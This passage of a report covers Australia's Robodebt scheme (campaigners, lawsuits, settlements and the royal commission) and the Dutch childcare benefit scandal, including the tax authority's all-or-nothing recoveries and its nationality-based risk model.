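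Both officials had retired from the public service by then. The day after the findings came out, the attorney-general told Parliament that all investigations arising from the royal commission were over, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

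### The dispute over Scott Morrison

The royal commission criticised Morrison over the difference between the minute he signed in February 2015 and the proposal he took to Cabinet in March. He knew that Social Services had said new legislation was necessary, yet the March papers stated without explanation that it was not. The commission found that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make that obvious inquiry". It also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice when claimants did not respond.

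Kilgour disagreed that Morrison should have noticed. She reasoned that the minute only allowed the departments to develop an idea, while the Cabinet proposal contained their final advice, on which ministers had to rely. Morrison was not a lawyer, and his portfolio had 51 proposals in that budget. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and worked mostly from summaries by the Department of Finance.

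She also doubted that asking would have helped. She thought the head of Social Services would probably have replied that his department now better understood how the plan complied with the law. The royal commission thought Wilson would have told Morrison that Human Services had apparently changed its position on averaging. That answer should have alarmed Morrison, because the commission also found he knew the Cabinet proposal involved averaging.

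The same day, Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that he had "relied upon, and followed" the departments' advice and that the advice was wrong. Kilgour's findings support him on both points. But he went further than she did in claiming that her report showed his evidence about the established practice "was not untrue". She found that officers had long averaged income as a last resort, but thought it unnecessary to decide whether anyone had told Morrison this before Cabinet approved the scheme. She also accepted that ministers are ultimately responsible for their departments' failures, even when they are not personally at fault.

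## How campaigners, senators and a court case ended Robodebt

The legal objections inside the two departments stayed secret for years, so people outside had to discover the problem from the debt letters. They began to do so in late 2016, when Human Services moved the scheme online. The department could now raise about 20,000 potential debts a week, up from about 20,000 a year, according to *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) by Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. Calls to the service from people with debt letters rose by 300%.

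### What reporters learned from claimants and staff

The newspaper stories of January 2017 showed that the system made mistakes but not why, and a minister could treat each mistake as an exception. On 10 January, Alan Tudge, the human services minister, learned that a long-serving Centrelink worker had explained the cause to a journalist.

Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces parts of the commission's account, including a worker's description of the system's faults. The worker said it counted some income twice because it misidentified employers, included income that should not have counted, miscalculated past benefits and added penalties that people did not owe. Managers' instructions made it hard for staff to correct errors, and staff could not check a result against evidence that the claimant or employer had already sent. Many of these faults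 did not involve averaging, so even a person with steady pay could get a wrong bill.

Tudge dictated comments for the journalist in less than 15 minutes, and none of them addressed incorrect debts. The government's media statement dismissed the worker's claims, but Human Services found that it needed to add a manual check. The royal commission took this as tacit confirmation that some of the claims were right.

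Cassandra Goldie, the head of the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare charities, had already complained to Tudge in December about a 10% penalty. Human Services routinely added it to debts when people had not responded. The law allowed the penalty only with evidence that the person had knowingly given misleading information or had failed to provide information they were obliged to give. In the first online version of the scheme, about 72% of debts carried the penalty, including debts of people who had moved house and never seen a letter.

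### The #NotMyDebt campaign

People with wrong debts at first had little idea how many others there were. Over the New Year weekend that began on 30 December 2016, volunteers set up the #NotMyDebt website and social media accounts, according to the knowledge-management magazine RealKM (2019). Lyndsey Jackson, the main organiser, built the site with the government's own version of the Drupal publishing software, according to the description of Jackson's talk about the campaign, *Resisting Algorithms of Mass Destruction*. Asher Wolf, a freelance journalist and activist, promoted the site online.

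Many of the volunteers were mothers who had taken time out of paid work to care for others. Jackson taught dozens of women web development, partly because the campaign needed help with the many stories people sent in, according to SBS's *Meet the regional mums taking on the government's automated debt recovery scheme*.

The volunteers wanted to gather as many accounts of false debts as possible in one place. According to RealKM, they also explained how to appeal, which was complicated because government policy kept changing, collected press coverage and publicised a Senate inquiry. GetUp, a campaigning organisation, offered an online tool called FraudStop. The tool sent a freedom-of-information request on a claimant's behalf, so they didn't have to search for payslips from five years earlier, and sent their local member of parliament a request for help.

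The stories were self-selected, and volunteers could not check them against Centrelink's files. But the stories could show the same error happening to people who had never met, which made it harder to blame individual claimants.

### Personal details in the press

The government tried to change the coverage. Rachelle Miller, Tudge's former media adviser, told the royal commission that she had first seen Robodebt as a "good story opportunity" because it suited the government's message about cracking down on welfare debt. When other attempts to counter the criticism failed, Tudge's office began giving journalists information about individual claimants. According to The New Daily (2023), Miller understood from legal advice that the office could do this if the information contradicted specific claims in an article. She also testified that Tudge pushed hard for case studies of people with debts.

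After the writer Andie Fox criticised Centrelink in an article, the department prepared three points about her for the journalist Paul Malone and said its lawyers had cleared them. Tudge's office added two quotations from Tudge and sent its own reply, accidentally attaching two internal briefings marked "for official use only". Guardian Australia revealed this in a report reproduced on the blog North Coast Voices.

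Tudge said he had wanted to put accurate information on the public record. An agency needs some way to answer a false accusation, but Centrelink could have explained its rules without discussing anyone's file. Holmes, the royal commissioner, told him the government's response made clear that anyone who criticised Centrelink publicly was "taking a risk", according to The New Daily (2023).

Miller testified that fewer people spoke to the media afterwards, "which was the intention", and that most of the critical personal stories stopped. North Coast Voices reproduces her evidence in extracts from the commission's report. Press interest might have faded anyway, but her testimony is strong evidence of the strategy's purpose because she worked on it and had little to gain by admitting its aim.

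### What senators could find out

The Senate committee that examined Robodebt could question officials in public and demand documents, and most of its members came from outside the government. In June 2017 it recommended that the government suspend the online system until it was procedurally fair, but could not make the government comply.

The royal commission thought early 2017 could have been a "watershed" that led the government to abandon the scheme or change it drastically. Instead, Human Services adjusted the process and kept averaging. After the Ombudsman's April report, ministers could say that an independent body had checked the system. The government's December 2016 budget update had also extended the scheme to three more years of income, up to 2017–18, so ending it would have meant giving up the expected savings. The commission found that Tudge knew the scheme was sending out inaccurate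 debts, including debts based on averaging.

Services Australia told the committee's second inquiry, which began in 2019, that about 79% of the people affected had received one of three payments for unemployed people and students, who often have irregular earnings. It also said that only 1.1% of debts had gone through a formal internal review. Officials had assumed in 2014 that reviews and appeals would deal with the errors, but Victoria Legal Aid's clients often could not get a review without producing payslips or bank statements. Many who did get one found that the reviewing officer had also averaged their income.

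Ministers refused to give the committee their legal advice, claiming public interest immunity, under which a government withholds information because it believes disclosure would harm the public. The Senate could in theory treat a refusal as contempt, but in practice it relied on political pressure. Without the advice, the senators could document how the scheme treated people but could not prove how much the government knew about its legality. Their final report, in 2022, called for a royal commission.

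### Masterton's disappearing debt

Victoria Legal Aid decided it needed a ruling from a superior court, which would be public and carry more authority than the tribunal's private decisions. Its first client was Madeleine Masterton. In June 2018 Centrelink billed her A$3,725 plus a 10% penalty for a period several years earlier when she had been studying and working part time. In February 2019 her lawyers asked the Federal Court to find the debt and the penalty unlawful.

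Within a week Centrelink had cut the debt to A$603. It recalculated again without averaging, accepted the income she had originally reported and found that she owed nothing. The government argued that there was no longer a "justiciable matter", meaning a real dispute that a court could decide.

Federal courts in Australia rule only on actual disputes. That rule has a good purpose, and an agency should cancel a wrong debt, but together they would let a department avoid a ruling indefinitely by cancelling the debt of each person who sued, at a cost of a few thousand dollars each time. The court never decided whether the government's argument was correct, because Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case in June 2019. The Canberra Times reported that the government's barrister admitted the department had been wrong about Masterton's debt but asked the court to hear the two cases separately.

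The government already knew that more than one debt was at stake. In *Question without notice*, a speech to Parliament, Labor MP Alison Byrnes quoted legal advice from March 2019 on the Masterton case, which warned of "wider legal risks" in relying solely on averaged tax data. Byrnes said the responsible minister took no action for 240 days.

### Amato's case and the end of averaging

The second client, Deanna Amato, worked for the same employer throughout 2011–12. She switched from full-time to casual work when she began studying in February, and received a student payment for six fortnights from April to June. Averaging spread her earlier full-time wages over those fortnights and made her income look almost four times as high as it was.

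Centrelink sent eight letters to an address that Deanna Amato had left years before. She found out about the debt in 2018, when the government took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she sued, Centrelink used its powers to get her payslips from her employer, as it could have done at the start. It decided that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 and waived the debt. A freedom-of-information request later revealed that, by the department's own calculations, Centrelink had underpaid her by just over A$480.

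In September 2019, Victoria Legal Aid announced that Centrelink had wiped this debt too, but the case would still go to a hearing in December (*Centrelink waives another robo-debt as legal challenge continues*, 2019). Amato's case may have been harder to end because the government had taken money from her and, if the debt was unlawful, also owed her interest.

The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived the same month, so the government now faced a public hearing about a method that its own senior legal adviser considered unlawful. Events then moved quickly in November 2019:

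- On 11 November, Amato's lawyers filed their arguments against averaging, the reversed burden of proof, the penalty and the seizure of her refund.
- On 19 November, the department told staff that it would no longer raise a debt when averaged tax data was its only evidence. Information Age published part of the email. Gordon Legal filed its class action the same day.
- On 25 November, the government conceded in a letter to the court that Amato's debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful.
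- On 27 November, Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed.

The court declared that the government had not validly demanded the debt. According to a note to the orders, the department had no evidence that Amato's pay was steady, and the income she had declared suggested that it was not. The conclusion that she owed money was therefore "irrational", meaning in law that nobody could reasonably have reached it on that evidence. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) adds that the government agreed to pay her A$92 in interest and the court ordered it to pay her legal costs.

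The timing is strong evidence that the lawsuits stopped Robodebt. The government kept using averaging through almost three years of press coverage, campaigning and official inquiries, but stopped nine months after Masterton sued and two weeks before Amato's hearing. It confirmed it had changed the policy after legal advice about the court challenges. Ministers could answer a newspaper with a press release and refuse documents to senators, but at a court hearing they would have to defend the method in public, on a date they did not control, before a judge who could declare it unlawful.

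Other pressure contributed. Victoria Legal Aid has an interest in emphasising its own case, but it also credits individuals, advocates and community groups. The second Senate inquiry was holding hearings at the time, and the planned class action raised the possible cost from one woman's debt to hundreds of thousands of debts. But critics had argued since 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and the government gave way only when it had to answer that argument in court.

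Victoria Legal Aid needed clients who were willing to continue their lawsuits after their own debts had disappeared. Amato told her lawyers that she felt bad for the tens of thousands of people who had gone through the same thing without help.

### Refunds and the 2021 settlement

The Amato orders did not cancel anyone else's debt. Centrelink paused repayments on debts it found had relied on averaging, but did not immediately promise refunds. At the end of May 2020, six months after the orders, the government announced refunds that it estimated at A$721 million, according to Carney (2020). It eventually refunded A$746 million, by the royal commission's count.

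The class action sought more than refunds, claiming that the government had unjustly enriched itself and that its negligence had caused financial loss and distress. The two sides settled for about A$112 million in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. Only people from whom the government had collected money received a share. Split equally among the 381,000 people who had paid something, the settlement would come to about A$290 each.

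Community Legal Centres Australia describes most of the payments as nominal. The payments went a little beyond returning people's money, but did not really compensate them for the years they had spent believing they were in debt.

### The royal commission

Labor promised a royal commission before it won the May 2022 election, and established one on 18 August. The government asked the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, to find out who created the scheme and why, how officials handled concerns and complaints, how the government used debt collectors, and what harm resulted.

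Many of the commission's formal powers resembled those of a Senate committee, but the new government did not have to protect its own past decisions, and it produced the internal documents that ministers had withheld from senators. The commission questioned witnesses about these documents over 303 hours of livestreamed hearings. It also received 1,099 submissions, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

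Claimants, Centrelink staff and reporters deserve most of the credit for exposing the false debts, which they did within weeks of the scheme's expansion. The royal commission was decisive in exposing what officials had known and concealed, which nobody outside government had been able to prove in six years of complaints, lawsuits and Senate hearings. Its evidence came three years after averaging had ended, so it could help with compensation and accountability but was too late to prevent any of the debts.

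Its report, published on 7 July 2023, made 57 recommendations. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed several changes that would have made Robodebt harder to launch or defend:

- Budget proposals should state whether they need new legislation, and the version sent to Cabinet ministers should include any legal advice on that question.
- Where an agency automates decisions, it should explain the process in plain language, give people a clear route to review and make its rules and algorithms available to independent experts.
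- The public service commissioner should be able to investigate former agency heads, so that they could not escape discipline by leaving.
- Parliament should repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents.

In November 2023 the government accepted every recommendation except the one on Cabinet documents, though some only in principle. By February 2026, according to officials, it had carried out the two on legal oversight and record-keeping in Ombudsman investigations. The number carried out is a poor measure of change, because some of the most important recommendations, including those on a legal framework for automation and a body to audit it, are only things the government "should consider". When the report came out, Community Legal Centres Australia noted that debt letters were still opaque and that some decisions to suspend payments were still automated.

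The commission decided that a special compensation scheme was not feasible because people's injuries differed so much. It suggested that raising benefit rates might be the best response. It also left open the possibility that victims could sue for misfeasance in public office.

### The A$475 million settlement

Misfeasance is harder to prove than negligence. A claimant must show that an official acted unlawfully and caused harm, and that the official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness and the likely harm. The commission's documents made such a claim possible. In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement, arguing that the judge would not have approved it if he had seen the new evidence.

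The appeal never reached a hearing. The two sides went to mediation in July 2025 and agreed on a new settlement, which Justice Jonathan Beach approved on 23 June 2026. He called Robodebt a "fiasco in public administration" in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The court set aside the 2021 orders with the government's consent, so no appeal court ruled on whether the first settlement had been fair. The government did not admit liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*. Because the case settled, the allegations of misfeasance against five senior officials never went to trial.

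The government will pay up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the payment scheme. This is in addition to the A$112 million from 2021. A litigation funder that financed part of the appeal asked for A$71.25 million of the compensation, but the judge allowed A$35 million.

Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment:

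| Claimant's situation | Fixed payment | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid some or all of a debt that rested wholly on averaging | A$1,750 | None |
| Paid more than they owed after a recalculation | A$1,750 | None |
| Had an averaged debt but paid none of it | A$1,000 | That the debt caused them loss |
| Owed at least as much as they had paid after a recalculation | A$1,000 | That the debt caused them loss |
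| Was close to someone whose death the debt contributed to, and became mentally ill as a result | None | Individual assessment only |

In an individual assessment, a person can receive up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm linked to financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. People whose debts were never based on averaging get nothing. If the casual worker in the earlier example had paid the A$6,100 she did not owe, she would already have her money back and could take A$1,750 without further proof. To receive more for her distress or for an illness, she would again have to collect evidence about events from years earlier, although the government would no longer judge it.

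Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered. That is fewer than a third of the 433,000 who had received averaged debts. Late registration closed on 15 May 2026, and any compensation money left over goes back to the government.

The government has promised to exempt the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Without the exemption from income tests, the compensation could have reduced a person's current benefits.

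As of 21 October 2026, Services Australia still expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start individually assessed payments in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated that day. Someone who received a false debt when the scheme went online in late 2016, and who wants compensation for the illness it caused, will have waited more than 11 years by then.

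## How Dutch childcare benefit rules made small errors ruinous

The Dutch tax authority often demanded back a whole year of childcare benefit over a real but small error, such as an unpaid fee or a missing signature. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, and the affair brought down the cabinet in 2021.

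### A benefit that parents receive before anyone checks it

Childcare benefit began in 2005 and covers part of the cost of childcare. Parents pay the rest, called the personal contribution. Families with the lowest incomes get the largest benefits. Parents apply with their expected income and childcare hours. The tax authority pays them in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. Paying first and checking later was a political choice, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). As a result, even an honest parent whose plans changed could end the year in debt.

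Before 2005, childcare providers supplied the data. The new system made parents responsible for its accuracy, even though some left the paperwork to a childcare centre or childminder, according to the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025). Until 2011 the tax authority's computer systems were so poor that it could check claims only afterwards, sometimes five years later. A parent who misunderstood a rule could repeat the mistake for years before hearing about it.

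In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, the cabinet argued in effect that an office paying so many benefits had to work like a machine. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

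### A whole year's benefit for one missing payment

Under the all-or-nothing approach, the tax authority set a year's benefit at zero if it found a fault in the claim. Parents then had to repay the full amount they had received, which they had already spent on childcare.

Suppose a single mother's childcare costs €15,000 a year. The benefit covers 90% of this, or €13,500, and she has to pay the remaining €1,500. She can prove she paid €1,200. She either never paid the other €300 or paid it in cash and has no receipt.

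| Method | What she owes |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing: reclaim the whole benefit | €13,500 |
| Reclaim only the missing contribution | €300 |
| Proportionate: pay 90% of the €14,700 in costs that she can show somebody paid | €270 |

A better-off family whose benefit covered a third of the same costs would owe €5,000 for the same missing €300. The penalty therefore depended on how much help a family needed, not on the size of its mistake.

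The law did not require the tax authority to withdraw the whole benefit over small errors. In 2009 the authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at zero when parents had not paid their contribution. He recommended judging each case on its merits and saw room for a proportionate benefit, but called the strict reading, which allowed zero, "arguable". The tax authority chose the strict reading because it believed it was dealing with fraudsters. It won in court and then treated administrative errors the same way.

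Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, at first wanted the parents in one case to pay only their missing contributions. After the Council of State upheld full recovery of the benefit in December 2012, his officials told him that he no longer had a legal alternative. The tax authority had chosen this harsh rule and asked judges to approve it, then treated their approval as a reason the rule could not change.

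In late 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the contribution that parents had failed to pay. Officials at the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for childcare policy, opposed a change, and neither department's minister pursued it. The Council of State abandoned its earlier rulings in October 2019, and the cabinet introduced proportionate benefits that December. Parliament had not amended the repayment rules in the meantime, so judges and officials could probably have read the law more leniently all along.

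### Treating every client of an agency as a suspect

In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Politicians demanded tougher action, and the tax authority set up a team known as CAF to go after people who organised benefit fraud. The team concentrated on childcare centres and childminding agencies. When it suspected one of fraud, the tax authority could stop the benefits of all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before looking at any individual claim.

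Senior officials called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed that 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were not. They had no figures to support the ratio, and even if it was right, they had accepted that 20 in every 100 families would lose their benefit without having done anything wrong. In 2015 they noted that politicians ought to consider this "dilemma". The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, and the inquiry found no record of what had happened to it.

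Checking parents' paperwork could not reliably distinguish fraud from mistakes. According to a project proposal at the social affairs ministry, most childminding agencies had inaccurate contracts or timesheets. A strict enough inspection would therefore find faults almost anywhere. The ministry planned to put bad agencies out of business by cutting off benefits to parents with faulty records, whom it called "parents committing fraud".

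In the CAF 11 case, the tax authority consulted criminal investigators and prosecutors and concluded that it had no evidence of fraud by the childcare organisation, but it pursued the parents anyway. Peter Veld, who ran the tax authority, testified that he had insisted on people being able to get wrong decisions corrected. But the decisions were unclear, and the tax authority handled objections slowly and without enough independence from the officials who had made the decisions.

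The benefits department also had a financial incentive to be strict. It received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup the same amount every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. Every whole-year reclaim helped it meet that target, whether the parent had cheated or lost a receipt.

### The label that ruled out a payment plan

People who owed benefit money could normally ask for a personal repayment plan. The tax authority set monthly instalments they could afford and stopped asking for payments after two years, although it could still deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds for another three years.

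The tax authority refused such a plan if it thought the debt was probably due to "malice or gross negligence". A person with this label had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which for the mother in the example meant €562.50 a month. If she fell behind, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home, and there was generally no time limit on recovery. Debt counsellors could also turn her away because of the label.

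Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. A later random check found it unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020. In those cases, officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parents why. Parents often received the label because they were late in reporting that childcare had stopped.

A parent could get the label just for owing a large amount. An official memo from February 2016 proposed quickly clearing 7,000 requests for repayment plans by labelling, without checking, everyone who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare benefit. The inquiry could not establish whether anyone had acted on the memo. But the benefits agency's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) confirms that in some periods a debt above a certain amount led directly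 to the label. The mother's missing €300 would have become a debt of €13,500, and the tax authority could then have treated the size of that debt as a sign of bad intent.

### The model that chose which claims to check

From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority also used a learned model, the risk classification model, to select childcare and housing benefit claims for checking. It worked in three steps each month:

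1. Training on past examples of correct and incorrect applications produced a scorecard, which gave values to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare.
2. Software applied the scorecard to new applications and to changes in existing ones, giving each a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. They could not see which indicators had raised a score.

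A high score from the model led to a check by an official, who decided whether the family was entitled to benefit. During the check, new claimants waited for payment, while families that had reported a change kept receiving their old amount. Officials applied the strict rules and reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. That rate measures how often they found a fault under those rules, and is weak evidence of how often they found fraud.

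One indicator in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority said it had used this since 2013, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found documents proving its use from March 2016 to October 2018. Being foreign raised the score, but never enough by itself to trigger a check. Nationality was relevant to entitlement mainly because foreign parents had to be living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for that. The tax authority dropped the nationality indicator when retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

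The regulator found three unlawful uses of nationality:

- The tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need. In January 2020 it still held them for 110,000 people.
- It had used nationality in the model, although a less intrusive method was available.
- It had used nationality in looking for organised fraud, for example by requesting counts of applications by nationality.

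It judged that using nationality in the model and in the search for organised fraud was also discriminatory. The model did not use second nationality and treated dual nationals as Dutch.

After the nationality question was removed, the model still used an indicator related to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number. The model's documentation described it as a way to determine how long someone had been in the country. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls this kind of indicator a proxy, meaning a seemingly neutral feature that is correlated with a protected one. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, sent parliament an analysis showing that the model had disproportionately selected single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality.

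### Whether this was an algorithm scandal

Amnesty International focused on the model, arguing in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) that discrimination was "central to the design" of the system from the start. The regulator's findings support much of this, as do figures published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. In 2014 the odds of the model selecting a person of foreign descent were 8.4 times the odds for others.

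The 2020 parliamentary inquiry blamed the law, the tax authority and the courts. Its report briefly described the model and noted the regulator's finding of discrimination. But its conclusions are weak evidence against Amnesty's account, because parliament had excluded risk profiles from the inquiry's remit. A later House of Representatives inquiry did examine them. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that using data to fight fraud had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment, but still held all three branches of government responsible for the wider failure.

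Several facts suggest that the model was not the main cause of the ruinous debts. The tax authority adopted the all-or-nothing approach four years before it had the model. It also told the regulator that it had not used the model to choose CAF cases. It did pass some risk scores to the people working on those cases, contrary to what the government had told parliament in December 2021. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the government had recognised about 5,500 as victims of the affair by January 2024. Those 5,500 are a minority of the tens of thousands of parents involved, and some of them may have been harmed in ways unrelated to the model.

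The tax authority also used the model for housing benefit. After selection, 612 of 66,828 housing benefit applications (0.9%) led to the malice label, compared with 3,085 of 26,054 childcare applications (11.8%). The label was about 13 times as common in childcare, where the debts were larger. The two groups of applicants differed, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it fits the view that the damage depended mostly on what officials did after the model selected someone.

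The benefits agency also compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* reports no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly. Officials telephoned the family or childcare provider in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others, but in the model's cases they more often marked the person for checks on every future change. Two outside professors reviewed the work, but the agency's own staff read the files and did not judge whether any decision was right. The housing benefit comparison group was also unsuitable. Officials applied the same strict rules to everyone, so they could have treated both groups equally and still treated them badly.

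The CAF parents would have lost whole years of benefit even without the model. If the all-or-nothing approach had not applied, the model would still have delayed payments and unfairly singled out foreigners and poor families, which is a serious wrong, but a missing €300 would have cost parents about €300. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes the model as a small but important and underexposed part of the scandal. Discrimination also went well beyond the model, as Equinet's odds ratio for the CAF investigations in 2014 was 16.1, almost twice the model's.

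### What happened to the families

Families lost their homes, and marriages broke up. The tax authority admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. DutchNews reported in 2024 that social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

The committee on child removals, chaired by Mariëtte Hamer, interviewed children, parents and care workers to learn how a benefit debt could lead to a child being removed from home. Sudden debt caused stress, mental illness, job losses and conflict between partners, and relations between parents and children got worse. Parents who were ashamed of being called fraudsters often hid the reason for the family's problems, so some children blamed themselves. Care workers rarely analysed what had caused a family's problems, so they did not deal effectively with the underlying debt and poverty.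 Many of the children have lasting mental health problems or never finished their education.

The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the affair damaged family life so badly that it led to a child's removal. It thought these removals would probably not have happened if someone had stabilised the families earlier. Some of the families already had problems, which the affair made worse. The conclusion is based on the accounts of families who took part, which cannot show how many of the 1,600 children would have stayed at home if the tax authority had never billed their parents.

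## How the Dutch affair came out and the cabinet resigned

In November 2010, the Dutch parliament first took up the cause of parents who faced ruinous demands to repay childcare benefits. The cabinet resigned over such demands in January 2021. Ministers received many warnings during those ten years. Parents, a lawyer, an ombudsman, MPs and reporters each uncovered part of what had happened, while the highest administrative court approved the method behind the demands for most of that time.

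### Warnings to ministers, 2010 to 2016

The first warning concerned De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency that offered care without the personal contribution parents had to pay by law. On 22 November 2010 the MP De Mos proposed a motion asking the government to recover the money from fraudulent agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. The House of Representatives adopted it. In January 2011 the government replied that parents were responsible for their own claims and could sue an agency that had misled them, but De Appelbloesem had gone bankrupt six months earlier. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister who co-signed the reply, later testified that he had not known about the bankruptcy.

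The Dutch House of Representatives' 2020 inquiry found that officials told Weekers in October 2012 that the De Appelbloesem bills were about as large as a normal annual salary. It also found that in August 2013 officials told the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that many of them thought full recovery was a very harsh penalty for parents who had acted out of ignorance. He asked them to explain the rules better to parents. Over the next ten months he received letters from or on behalf of parents who had to repay amounts from €8,000 to more than €30,000, and he answered that he could not intervene in individual cases.

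Asscher's main response was a plan to replace the benefit with a system called direct funding. When he announced it in September 2014, the Socialist MP Tjitske Siderius objected that it would not help people already in debt. He referred her to the finance ministry, and the House rejected her motion for an independent investigation. By September 2016, 20,000 parents had childcare benefit debts that they could not pay off in the normal way. The government abandoned direct funding in April 2018 without introducing it.

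Eric Wiebes, who succeeded Weekers in 2014, came close to questioning the policy. In January 2016 he wrote on a document that reclaiming only the unpaid contributions seemed reasonable to him, although he knew it was not in line with the law. He called a meeting about De Parel, another childcare organisation suspected of fraud. By his account, officials responded with "an appalling stream of vitriol" about the parents, and he left believing the parents were thoroughly malicious. The House then voted down a motion to reclaim only the unpaid contributions from De Parel's parents.

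Most of these warnings reached ministers as part of a fraud case, which made the parents look like suspects and their bills like a side effect of catching criminals. Asscher testified that the fraud at De Appelbloesem had made him more cautious about intervening. Nobody told ministers, and they did not ask, how many parents had lost a whole year's benefit over a small fault.

### The CAF 11 parents and their lawyer

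In 2014 the tax authority stopped the benefits of 232 families who used the same childminding agency. This became known as the CAF 11 case, after the team that looked for organised benefit fraud. The authority demanded back almost all the benefit these families had received since 2012. It did not tell them which documents were missing or wrong, so they could not explain clearly why they objected. It also took far too long to answer their objections.

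Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, asked the National Ombudsman to investigate, and he referred her to the tax authority's complaints department. When that got her nowhere, she went back to him in March 2016, and he referred her there again. Ombudsmen often expect people to complain to the agency first so that it can correct ordinary mistakes. But the CAF 11 parents had already been objecting to the agency for more than a year, so the rule only delayed them further. The Ombudsman opened his investigation in November 2016.

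Meanwhile, one of the parents had taken the tax authority to court and won some benefit and damages. The authority appealed, and on 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, rejected the appeal. It found that the authority had stopped the payments carelessly and against the rules on suspending benefits. *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), an investigation the finance ministry commissioned from the accounting firm PwC, calls the ruling a break with the trend.

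The lawsuit won the parents a binding judgment that the authority had broken the law, which years of complaints had not done. But the judgment concerned how the authority had stopped the payments, and it left the all-or-nothing approach in place. The authority also continued to ask the other parents for documents.

### The Palmen memo

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer, became the benefits department's coordinator for legal quality in September 2016. Her managers asked her to examine the CAF 11 file after the Ombudsman began his investigation. Five days after the court ruling, she sent them a memo concluding that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. She asked how managers could have allowed staff to stop the benefits of 300 people for an invalid reason and then ignore objections for two years.

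One manager wanted a sentence changed before the memo went to the director. Palmen had written that nobody had consulted her about the appeal to the Council of State and that she would have advised against it. The new sentence said only that the department could or should have made a different choice.

The managers discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March 2017. Nobody passed it to the secretary who filed their papers, and it had no date, addressee or signature, so later searches were less likely to find it.

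The department invited González Pérez to talks. She wanted a single settlement for all her clients, but the department would compensate a parent only after seeing that parent's documents. It also opposed Palmen's proposal for settlement agreements because parents who signed one would lose their right to appeal. This was a reasonable concern, but the department was again asking parents for the paperwork that had caused their problems. Palmen testified that she did not feel that the people at the meeting were looking for solutions. In June 2017 González Pérez suspended the talks and took the case to Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP.

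### Why the Ombudsman's report changed so little

The Ombudsman published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play") on 9 August 2017. He found that the tax authority had put the parents in an impossible position for a long time. He recommended that it apologise, compensate them and reassess rejected objections from parents who had supplied the required information. He also wanted it to tell people in future exactly which documents were missing.

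The authority accepted the conclusions and replied that it had already changed its working methods in 2016. It planned to apologise only to parents who turned out to have been entitled to the benefit, and anyone who wanted damages had to apply individually. Wiebes commented on a draft plan for apologies that "we should not be too humble". The Ombudsman could not order the authority to do more.

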